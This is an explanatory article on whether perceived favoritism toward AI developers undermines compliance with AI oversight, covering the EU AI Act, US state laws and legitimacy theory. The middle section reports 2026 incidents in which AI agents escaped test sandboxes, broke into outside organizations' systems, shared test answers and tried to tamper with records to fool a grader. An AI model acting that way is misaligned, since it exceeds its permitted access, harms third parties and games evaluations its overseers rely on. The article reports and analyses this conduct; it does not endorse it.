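# Perceived Unequal Treatment of AI Companies and the Legitimacy of AI Oversight

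## AI oversight, legitimacy and unequal treatment

AI oversight is the set of laws, agencies, audits and voluntary commitments that governments and companies use to try to keep AI development safe. Most of it concerns large AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose models. A common complaint is that these companies get away with conduct that would get anyone else penalized. Perceived favoritism, the belief that some companies are treated more leniently than others in the same position, can matter whether or not the complaint is right in a given case, because people act on what they believe.

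If AI companies seem to be treated unequally, companies might take less care to obey safety rules, or citizens might stop wanting the rules. Evidence for one effect is weak evidence for the other, because they involve different people.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest law, the AI Act, which has taken effect in phases since 2024. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, began to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The rules bind any company that puts such a model on the European market under its own name, wherever the company is based. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, or single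 steps of arithmetic (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Providers must document the model, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 operations the act presumes a "systemic risk", and the provider must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

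The AI Office can demand information, ask for access to a model in order to test it, require measures that reduce risk, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It prefers to start with what the European Commission, on its help pages for the act, calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers when those are not enough. Under *Article 101*, an intentional or negligent breach can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30% of it, while the largest companies can never be fined more than 3%. The article requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate, which makes the extreme case unlikely.

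In the United States, three states have passed laws aimed at the most advanced models. California's came first, in September 2025. The statute (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws) covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. All of them must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing risks of catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident). Only these larger companies face the law's penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

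New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has the same $500 million threshold and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two laws. Even so, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three statutes are similar enough to work as a national standard, since the big developers operate in all three states.

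A draft Senate bill of September 2026 would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). For now, the government relies largely on promises. Six companies have made a voluntary agreement with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

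### Whose behavior could change

Compliance means doing what a rule requires, whatever the reason. Large AI developers have most of the duties, so their compliance affects safety most directly.

Smaller developers have fewer duties, as do many open-weight developers, who let anyone download a model's parameters. The EU exempts free and open-source models from some of the paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, which almost no modification does. In California, a frontier developer with revenue under $500 million must still file the short report and the incident notices, but the statute's civil penalty applies only to developers above that threshold. A company's attitude to the rules can probably affect its behavior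 more where the law requires little or imposes no fine.

Some AI rules also apply to businesses that use AI without training a frontier model. Since August 2026, the EU has required companies "providing or deploying certain AI systems" to disclose that AI is involved (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Chatbots must identify themselves as machines, and deepfakes must be labeled. National authorities enforce much of this. These businesses far outnumber frontier developers, so the authorities will have to rely on most of them to comply without being inspected.

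The public is in a different position because these laws require almost nothing of ordinary people. A citizen who thinks AI oversight is rigged therefore has almost no AI safety law to disobey in protest. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the RAISE Act does not regulate ordinary users as a separate class, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* adds that private individuals cannot sue under it. Fraud committed with a chatbot falls under ordinary criminal law.

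Citizens can withdraw their support or their help. Support means wanting a rule or regulator to exist, and people express it through votes, opinion polls and pressure on legislators. Support differs from trust, because a person can want a strict AI regulator and think the present one is useless.

Oversight needs help from witnesses who think that reporting a problem will lead to action. The AI Office runs a complaint tool that any person or company can use, a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, and a channel for businesses that build on another company's model. California also takes incident reports from the public, though its statute requires the state to review developers' reports and only allows it to review others. The statute also forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who assess catastrophic risks and report a danger.

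### Legitimacy and fairness

Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to make rules and that people ought to obey it. People can differ in this belief, so the AI Office could have a lot of legitimacy among citizens and very little among developers. A company that sees an authority as legitimate has a reason to comply even when nobody is checking. The rival explanation for compliance is deterrence, in which the company obeys because it expects that getting caught would be worse for it than obeying.

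Two kinds of fairness may contribute to legitimacy. Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of outcomes, such as who pays a fine and how much. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an authority makes and applies its decisions, apart from what it decides. A developer might think a fine is far too high but agree that the regulator gave it a proper hearing, while a competitor might think the amount is about right but the process was unfair.

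Research on procedural justice has mostly dealt with encounters between individuals. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, applied the concept to companies in a study of Australian nursing homes. Drawing on earlier work by the psychologists Gerald Leventhal and Tom Tyler, they distinguished six facets of procedural justice. The right-hand column below applies each to AI.

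| Facet | Meaning in business regulation | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Different businesses get the same treatment | Two developers that miss the same reporting deadline get the same response |
| Accuracy | The authority does what is necessary to get the decision right | The AI Office tests a model before it orders a recall |
| Correctability | A business can take a complaint about unfair treatment to some other body | The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine |
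| Control | A business can influence the process and the decision | The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer before it imposes a fine |
| Impartiality | The authority has no bias | A developer's home country or political friends make no difference |
| Ethicality | The authority respects the rights of the business | California lets developers black out trade secrets in the documents they publish |

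Favoritism breaches consistency because two companies in the same position get different treatment, and it breaches impartiality because the reason for the difference is who the company is. An agency can also be inconsistent without being biased, for example if it is understaffed and investigates whichever cases happen to reach it. An onlooker who sees only the results may not be able to tell the difference. Makkai and Braithwaite thought of bias mainly in terms of race, sex, age and nationality, and their survey question on impartiality asked managers about bias against them as individuals. Extending impartiality to cover a company's size or connections is reasonable, but their survey did not test this.

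Consistency and impartiality are probably the facets that matter most to people who have no case of their own. Outsiders can compare two cases in the news and ask why they ended differently, but they never experience the safeguards in Article 101, which protect the developer under investigation. A favored company may also receive all the other facets in full, including a hearing and an appeal.

### Unequal rules, enforcement and influence

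"Unequal treatment" covers at least three different things, and people who complain about it often run them together.

The rules themselves can treat companies unequally. California's $500 million threshold, for example, puts the extra burden on large developers, the reverse of the usual complaint. The legislature explained in the statute that it wanted to follow the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Whether such a threshold counts as favoritism depends on whether small and large developers are in the same position, which people dispute.

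Even when a rule is the same for everyone, a regulator can enforce it selectively by applying it to some violators and letting others go. In 2026, AI models from several developers broke into outside companies' computer systems. Enforcement would be selective if a regulator pursued one of those developers and ignored another for the same conduct. Europe has already had a milder case. In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office promised to treat companies that had signed its code of practice as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment at once. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The advantage to signatories was small because the Commission could not yet fine any provider of these models, whether or not it had signed.

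Companies can also have unequal influence over how rules are made. The extreme case is regulatory capture, where an industry controls or strongly sways the agency that regulates it. In a milder example, California has each large developer write its own frontier AI framework and can penalize the developer for not following it. A reasonable argument for this is that the developer knows its models best and the technology changes faster than statutes. But a small business that has to label its deepfakes does not get to draft the labeling rule.

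Secrecy makes this third kind of inequality hard to check. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI. The coalition argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework "should be developed in a transparent manner". Outsiders had no text from which to judge who had shaped it.

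### From an event to a change in behavior

The worry about favoritism rests on a series of causal steps, each of which can fail even if the others hold. First, an authority does something that people come to believe shows favoritism. For example, a regulator drops a case or a legislature softens a bill. People then see the authority as having less right to make rules, so they comply less or support oversight less.

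New York cut the maximum penalty for a developer's first violation of its AI law from $10 million to $1 million, and for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million. Morrison Foerster presents this as bringing the law closer to California's. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that California's maximum also started at $10 million. People could see the two cuts as concessions to the same industry or as an effort to align the states' laws, depending on how much they trust the legislatures. Most people will have heard of neither cut, but they can also come to believe in favoritism without any specific event, from a general sense that big companies always win.

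The second link fails when people blame something other than the authority. They may decide that the company is a bully or that one official is weak, and still think the law deserves obedience. It also fails when their opinion of the authority was already too low to fall further.

A regulator's loss of legitimacy can affect companies' compliance and public support for regulation differently. A developer that has lost all respect for a regulator may still comply to avoid fines or because its customers insist on it. Citizens who have lost respect for the same regulator may want less regulation or a tougher regulator. Compliance can also drop without any loss of legitimacy. Under conditional cooperation, a company is willing to obey as long as enough others do, so it may stop once it sees its rivals breaking the rules, whatever it thinks of the authorities.

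Causation can also run the other way, because people who already distrust a government are likely to see favoritism in whatever it does. A survey that finds the two beliefs together therefore cannot show which came first. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment in which they tell a random half of the participants about a case of lenient treatment and compare their answers with everyone else's. But such experiments usually measure what people say in the next few minutes, which is quite different from how a company behaves over several years.

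## Enforcement against AI companies in 2026

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computer systems of outside organizations during tests. *Why aren’t AI companies being charged for hacking?* (mortoray, 2026), written by a programmer in October, lists the break-ins and adds, "Consequences so far: none." If "consequences" means penalties, that was still accurate in early December. But several authorities had opened inquiries, and the main obstacle to criminal charges is a rule about intent that also protects individuals.

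### The break-ins

In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), the models reached the open internet on 9 July and two days later entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. OpenAI said the models thought Hugging Face might store the test answers, KQED reported. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and, according to Above the Law, contacted law enforcement. It publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

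Earlier, in May, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers. OpenAI disclosed neither case until outside researchers had found it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. By the autumn, incidents had also involved government websites in the United States and Australia. OpenAI has also admitted to California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

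After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own test records and disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed. It later disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left some tests connected to the internet, although it had told the models they were offline. Meta gave a similar explanation when it disclosed one break-in, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's case took longest to come out. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May, but the Wall Street Journal reported this only in September, according to *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026).

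Much of the public record comes from the companies. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, to examine the Hugging Face case, but it limited their access and time and kept the final say over what they published.

### How hacking law treats a person and a company

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. Its simplest offense is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. To convict a woman who broke into a company's server and copied files, a prosecutor would have to prove the three points below. The right-hand column applies them to a developer whose model does the same thing during a test.

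| What a prosecutor must prove | A person breaks into a server | A developer's model breaks in during a test |
|---|---|---|
| Access | She did it herself | The model did it, and courts may or may not treat that as access by the developer |
| No authorization | The owner never gave permission | The owner never gave permission |
| Intent | She chose the server and knew it was off limits | No employee chose the server or told the model to enter it |

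Access is probably the smaller problem. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, which offers an AI agent that shops for its users. The appeals court reasoned that when a user sends the agent to Amazon's site, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. By the same reasoning, a developer that instructs an agent in its own test may be the one that accessed the server. But a test that goes wrong is very different from a shopping trip, and another court might decide otherwise.

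Intent is much harder to prove. Under Justice Department rules quoted in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), prosecutors must be ready to show that the accused already knew, when the break-in happened, why the access was not allowed. The woman knew she had no permission, whereas OpenAI says it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face days later. CyberScoop concludes that a human who did what the models did would almost certainly face charges. Even so, Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider charging the companies under the current statute.

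Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents, they would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". But that change adds a human being whose intentions a court could attribute to the company, which the actual incidents lack. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

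The blogger mortoray thinks the intent is already there because the companies chose to train models for security work, which includes breaking into systems. On this view, someone who sets out to hack one system and ends up in another still intended to hack. OpenAI did tell its models to hack, but the target was its own test, which it was entitled to attack. A freelance security tester could use the same defense if a client gave them the wrong address and they broke into a stranger's server. Bailey also helped develop policies that moved the Justice Department away from prosecuting good-faith security research, so individuals get some leniency in this area too.

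In practice, the intent requirement helps anyone who leaves the decisions to software. Its wording does not favor large developers, but all the developers known to have benefited so far are large.

### Recklessness and civil liability

Cohen and colleagues argue that prosecutors could also use a separate clause of the act, which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and as a result "recklessly causes damage". A company that runs a model with strong hacking skills, turns down its safeguards and leaves it a link to the outside world might well count as reckless.

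However, the recklessness in that clause applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, so a prosecutor who cannot prove intent for the simplest offense will have the same difficulty here. Cohen and colleagues cite two cases that might help prosecutors. In 1991 an appeals court upheld a conviction over a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from its creator, Robert Morris. In 2021 a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car's system. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send the update, so only the damage was unintended in those cases. The AI companies say they intended neither the damage nor the access.

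Repeated incidents could change this. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney who specializes in AI governance, told CyberScoop that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly say it had not known what its models might do. That argument is strong for anything that happened after July, but weaker for Google, whose break-in took place in May, before any of these cases were public. For OpenAI, it depends on what the company knew about its own agents' behavior in May. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and ignoring signs has quite different implications for intent than missing them.

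Civil liability is the more promising route. The federal act lets victims sue, but only for harm caused by a violation of the act, so intent would still be at issue. Negligence does not require intent. Gabriel Weil, of the University of Houston Law Center, sees plausible grounds for a claim that OpenAI should have used a stronger sandbox and monitored it more closely.

California also has its own computer crime law, and since January 2026 the state has barred defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology used both laws to sue OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". One weak point may be that the rule against the autonomy defense refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents entered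 Hugging Face's systems, not the nonprofit's.

Hugging Face decided not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, cited a lack of resources and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. If a well-known company feels unable to sue OpenAI, a volunteer-run wiki is even less likely to try, and a right to sue will do little to hold large developers accountable.

### Official statements and a proposed change

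In June, before the break-ins became public, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the hacking statute against people who use AI to break into computers. FBI Director Kash Patel interpreted that task narrowly at a congressional hearing in September. He said the bureau needed to go after people who create rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". None of the four companies fits that description. Attorney General Todd Blanche took a broader position, saying that "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that".

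Tucker (2026) collected the views of former prosecutors in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. Kiran Raj, who specialized in cybersecurity law at the Justice Department, thought it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies had been trying to hack anyone. Michael Zweiback, who led a cybercrime unit in Los Angeles, thought prosecutors did have statutes they could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. In his view, if an agent then does substantial damage, the Justice Department has to decide whether to make an example of the company.

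Zweiback's remark matters for perceived favoritism because it describes a choice by prosecutors. When prosecutors have discretion, onlookers can reasonably ask how they use it, and prosecutors rarely explain a decision not to bring charges. If the law plainly ruled out charges, their absence would not be evidence of bias.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to narrow that discretion by rewriting the statute. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would create criminal and civil liability for people who operate AI agents and for those who develop them. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would be liable if they knew that an agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Both state attorneys general and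 the federal government could bring cases. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and it would remove most of the difference between the two columns of the table above.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's position as at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could not lead to convictions for the 2026 break-ins.

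### Why developers could keep most incidents to themselves

State AI laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to *Media Monitor*, the laws in California, New York and Illinois cover incidents that reach the catastrophe threshold (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) and those in which deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. California's law also covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone.

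The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and the $100 million that Delangue asked for is a tenth of the damage threshold. Deception comes closest to qualifying. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) points out that the agents tried to tamper with their own records to fool an automated grader. But this would count only if it made a catastrophe materially more likely, and OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test does not. The New York law had not yet taken effect, and MIT Technology Review concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose its incidents.

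A break-in that does little harm can be a sign of a worse one to come, but the thresholds don't account for this. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI said only the worst and most immediately harmful events will qualify. The laws also don't authorize governments to demand information about anything less than a catastrophe.

Critics of the industry have better evidence here than on criminal charges, although it concerns influence over the rules rather than enforcement. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required broader incident reporting, yearly audits and a kill switch for dangerous models. The governor vetoed it, and the state ended up with a narrower law after what MIT Technology Review describes as intense industry lobbying. This history is fair evidence for the view that AI companies help to write their own rules. It does not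 prove that the thresholds are wrong, since a legislature might also set them high to keep the number of reports manageable.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

Because the AI laws were of little use, state officials turned to consumer protection law. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, and Montana and California also made demands. Legislatures wrote these statutes for companies that cheat their customers, so they are not well suited to an escaped AI agent.

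California has gone furthest. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and heavily edited messages. The state wants changes to OpenAI's practices and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but the sum could be enormous if the court counted every user whom OpenAI had misled about safety.

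OpenAI also complained of unequal treatment, saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. The suit names only OpenAI, although three other companies disclosed break-ins. But OpenAI has had more known incidents than the others, including an attack that lasted two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Bonta also accuses it of obstructing the investigation. If that is true, a consistent regulator would treat OpenAI more harshly than its rivals.

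At the federal level, Hawley began a Senate inquiry, while some House Democrats called on OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their records of such incidents, according to *Media Monitor*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the labs should be "liable for what they build and generate". The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the agency began its investigation in the summer and asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

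The European Union's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. On 6 December, the European Commission still said it was assessing the companies' replies.

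An EU case might fail for legal reasons. The AI Act exempts research, and the models broke out during tests. The Commission could argue that a developer breaks the act's rules by failing to assess the risks of its internal research, but legal experts doubt that the act extends that far. The AI Office also did not have enforcement powers until three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. If the Commission drops the case on either ground, some people will probably blame favoritism, even though the reason was a gap in the law.

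### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic has also received unusually harsh treatment in a dispute unrelated to the break-ins. The company asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products it considers a danger to military systems.

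Courts have ruled differently on the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

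The designation fits the suspicion that a company's treatment depends on how well it gets along with the government. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that the authorities are lenient toward large AI developers as a group. Other developers can influence their models too, so the appeals court majority's reasoning could apply to any of them. If the Pentagon applied it only to the company that had asked for limits, the decision looks like a breach of impartiality, and the California court came close to saying so. The appeals court majority saw a security judgment instead. Either way, a rival developer watching the case may have learned more about the consequences of disagreeing with the Pentagon than about the consequences of breaking a safety rule.

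### Penalties and comparable cases

By early December 2026, no charge, fine or settlement over the break-ins had become public. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in mid-October that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges, and the lawsuits and inquiries reported since then have not yet produced a result. The FBI had announced no investigation as of late September, though it does not always announce them. Penalties may still come, since less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, which is early for a case against a large company.

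The small number of penalties amounts to favoritism only if others in the same position would have been penalized. The woman in her bedroom is a poor comparison because she meant to break in. A better one would be a start-up, a university lab or a hobbyist whose model escaped from a test and entered a stranger's server. No prosecution of that kind has come up in the debate over the 2026 break-ins. The nearest thing to a precedent is the Morris case, in which an individual's program did more damage than he intended, but he did mean to put it on other people's machines.

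A small developer might still have fared worse. It would have had fewer lawyers to answer a subpoena, less money to fight a lawsuit, and no assurance that former Justice Department officials would explain its lack of intent to the press. But this is a guess, as is the belief that the authorities would have let a small developer off.

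## The view that favoritism erodes compliance

Nobody has shown that prosecutors favored the large AI developers in 2026, but a belief in favoritism could do damage even if it is false. Two theories of why people obey the law could support this concern. Tom Tyler, a psychologist, thinks people obey mainly because they believe the authority deserves obedience. Margaret Levi, a political scientist, thinks they obey as part of a bargain, which lasts only while the government and other people keep to it. On either theory, a visible exemption is bad for compliance.

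### Tyler's theory of legitimacy

Tyler interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) about everyday laws, such as those on speeding and shoplifting, and about their dealings with the police and courts. He concluded that people obey the law more because they see it as legitimate than because they fear punishment. He also found that people judge an authority more by whether it acts fairly than by whether they get the result they wanted. For example, a driver who is fined after a proper hearing may think better of the court than one whose ticket is dismissed because the judge was in a hurry.

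Tyler later divided fair process into the quality of decisions and the quality of treatment, as Chan, Bradford and Stott explain in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (2023). Favoritism, such as excusing one developer's violations, makes a regulator's decisions less neutral and less consistent, and treating every developer respectfully does not repair that.

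Researchers disagree about why people care so much about process. In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people want a say because it improves their chances of a good result. Allan Lind and Tyler replied in 1988 that this doesn't explain why people care about politeness, which has no effect on the result. They proposed that people treat an authority's behavior as information about their own standing in a group they value. If they are right, a small developer that sees a regulator overlook a breach by Google learns that it counts for less than Google, even though nothing has happened to it. If Thibaut and Walker are right, the small developer learns that connections will help it more than good arguments when it deals with the regulator.

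Supporters of this view also doubt that a regulator can make up for lost legitimacy with bigger fines. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, accept that the risk of punishment sometimes produces compliance, but warn that threats can undermine people's own commitment to rules and authorities. This matters for AI because much of the relevant conduct takes place inside developers' own test systems, where threats have little effect.

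### Levi's contingent consent

Levi (1997), in *The Contingencies of Consent*, argues that citizens are unlikely to feel obliged to obey a government that has betrayed them or ignored their interests. Citizens who were willing to do their part also become less willing when they learn that others are not doing theirs. Levi developed her theory from military service and taxes, where the state asks for a sacrifice and each person would be better off if others made it instead.

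During the two world wars, the Canadian government asked English and French speakers for the same sacrifice. English speakers, who thought the government had kept its commitments to them, volunteered in large numbers, while French speakers hardly volunteered at all. French speakers believed that the federal government had broken its promises of bilingual education, according to Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*. They also worried, with good reason, that officers would give orders only in English, which some of them did not understand.

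In Levi's account, a government earns trust by keeping its promises, acting fairly and showing that it can and will punish free riders, who enjoy the benefits of a rule without contributing. People who consider the government untrustworthy and illegitimate obey only under coercion. Those who trust it obey if they believe it will make free riders obey too. Those who also consider it legitimate obey without coercion or assurance that others will obey.

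If a regulator openly exempts one AI developer from a testing rule, a rival that merely trusts the regulator loses its assurance that everyone has to obey. A rival that also considers the regulator legitimate could tolerate some cheating by others, but an exemption is different because the regulator itself approved it. If that rival stops seeing the regulator as fair, it may obey only when coerced. The regulator then has to pay for inspections and lawsuits to get compliance that used to be voluntary.

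Levi (2022), in *Trustworthy Government*, describes a "virtuous circle" in which a trustworthy government gets more cooperation, which helps it perform better and so earn more trust. The reverse can also happen. If developers think an AI regulator is unfair and stop reporting to it candidly, it will miss problems, and they will then think it incompetent as well.

*Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) combined the two theories and tested them on African survey data. It found evidence that trustworthy government and fair procedures go along with a greater willingness to obey. However, the data covered what people said about paying taxes, not whether they paid. *Tax Compliance as the Result of a Psychological Tax Contract* (Feld and Frey, 2006) similarly argues that willingness to pay taxes comes from the relationship between taxpayers and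 government as well as from deterrence.

### Conditional cooperation in the laboratory

Conditional cooperation has good experimental support. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), 44 students in Zurich played a game in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each student finished with 32 tokens. A student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything finished with 44, and a student who contributed everything while the others contributed nothing finished with 8.

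The students wrote down how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens, knowing that these answers might determine their earnings. A purely selfish player would answer zero every time, and 13 of the 44 did so. Half the students gave more when the others gave more, but most of these gave somewhat less than the others' average. Six students roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Because some people give nothing and most of the rest fall a little short, Fischbacher and colleagues expect contributions to "spiral downwards" when people play such games repeatedly. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined data from 17 replications, with more than 7,000 observations, and found the original pattern largely held.

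These experiments support the fear that one company's failure to comply will spread to others. They are weaker evidence about favoritism, because the students were reacting to other players and no authority had given anyone permission to keep their tokens.

### A threshold model

How far noncompliance spreads depends on how many others each company needs to see complying before it will comply too. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, calls this number a threshold and explains it with a riot. In a crowd of 100, one person will riot alone, another will join once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends with one broken window, although the two crowds are almost identical.

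The same reasoning applies to compliance. Imagine ten AI companies, numbered 0 to 9 by threshold, meaning how many other companies must comply before each one will. Company 0 complies whatever the others do, and Company 9 complies only if all nine others do. At first all ten comply, which meets even Company 9's threshold. Then the regulator exempts Company 0, which stops following the rule.

| Companies still complying | Others that each one sees complying | Company that stops next |
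|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 to 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 to 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 to 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 to 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| None | – | – |

Company 9 complies only if nine others do, and it now sees only eight, so it stops. That leaves Company 8 one short, so it stops too, and this continues down to Company 1, which stops because it is alone, so one exemption has ended all compliance.

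If all ten companies instead have a threshold of 5 and one is exempted, the other nine each still see eight others complying, so they keep complying. They do so even though their average threshold is slightly higher than the first group's, at 5 compared with 4.5. The outcomes differ because the first group's thresholds are spread out, so each departure leaves another company just short of its threshold.

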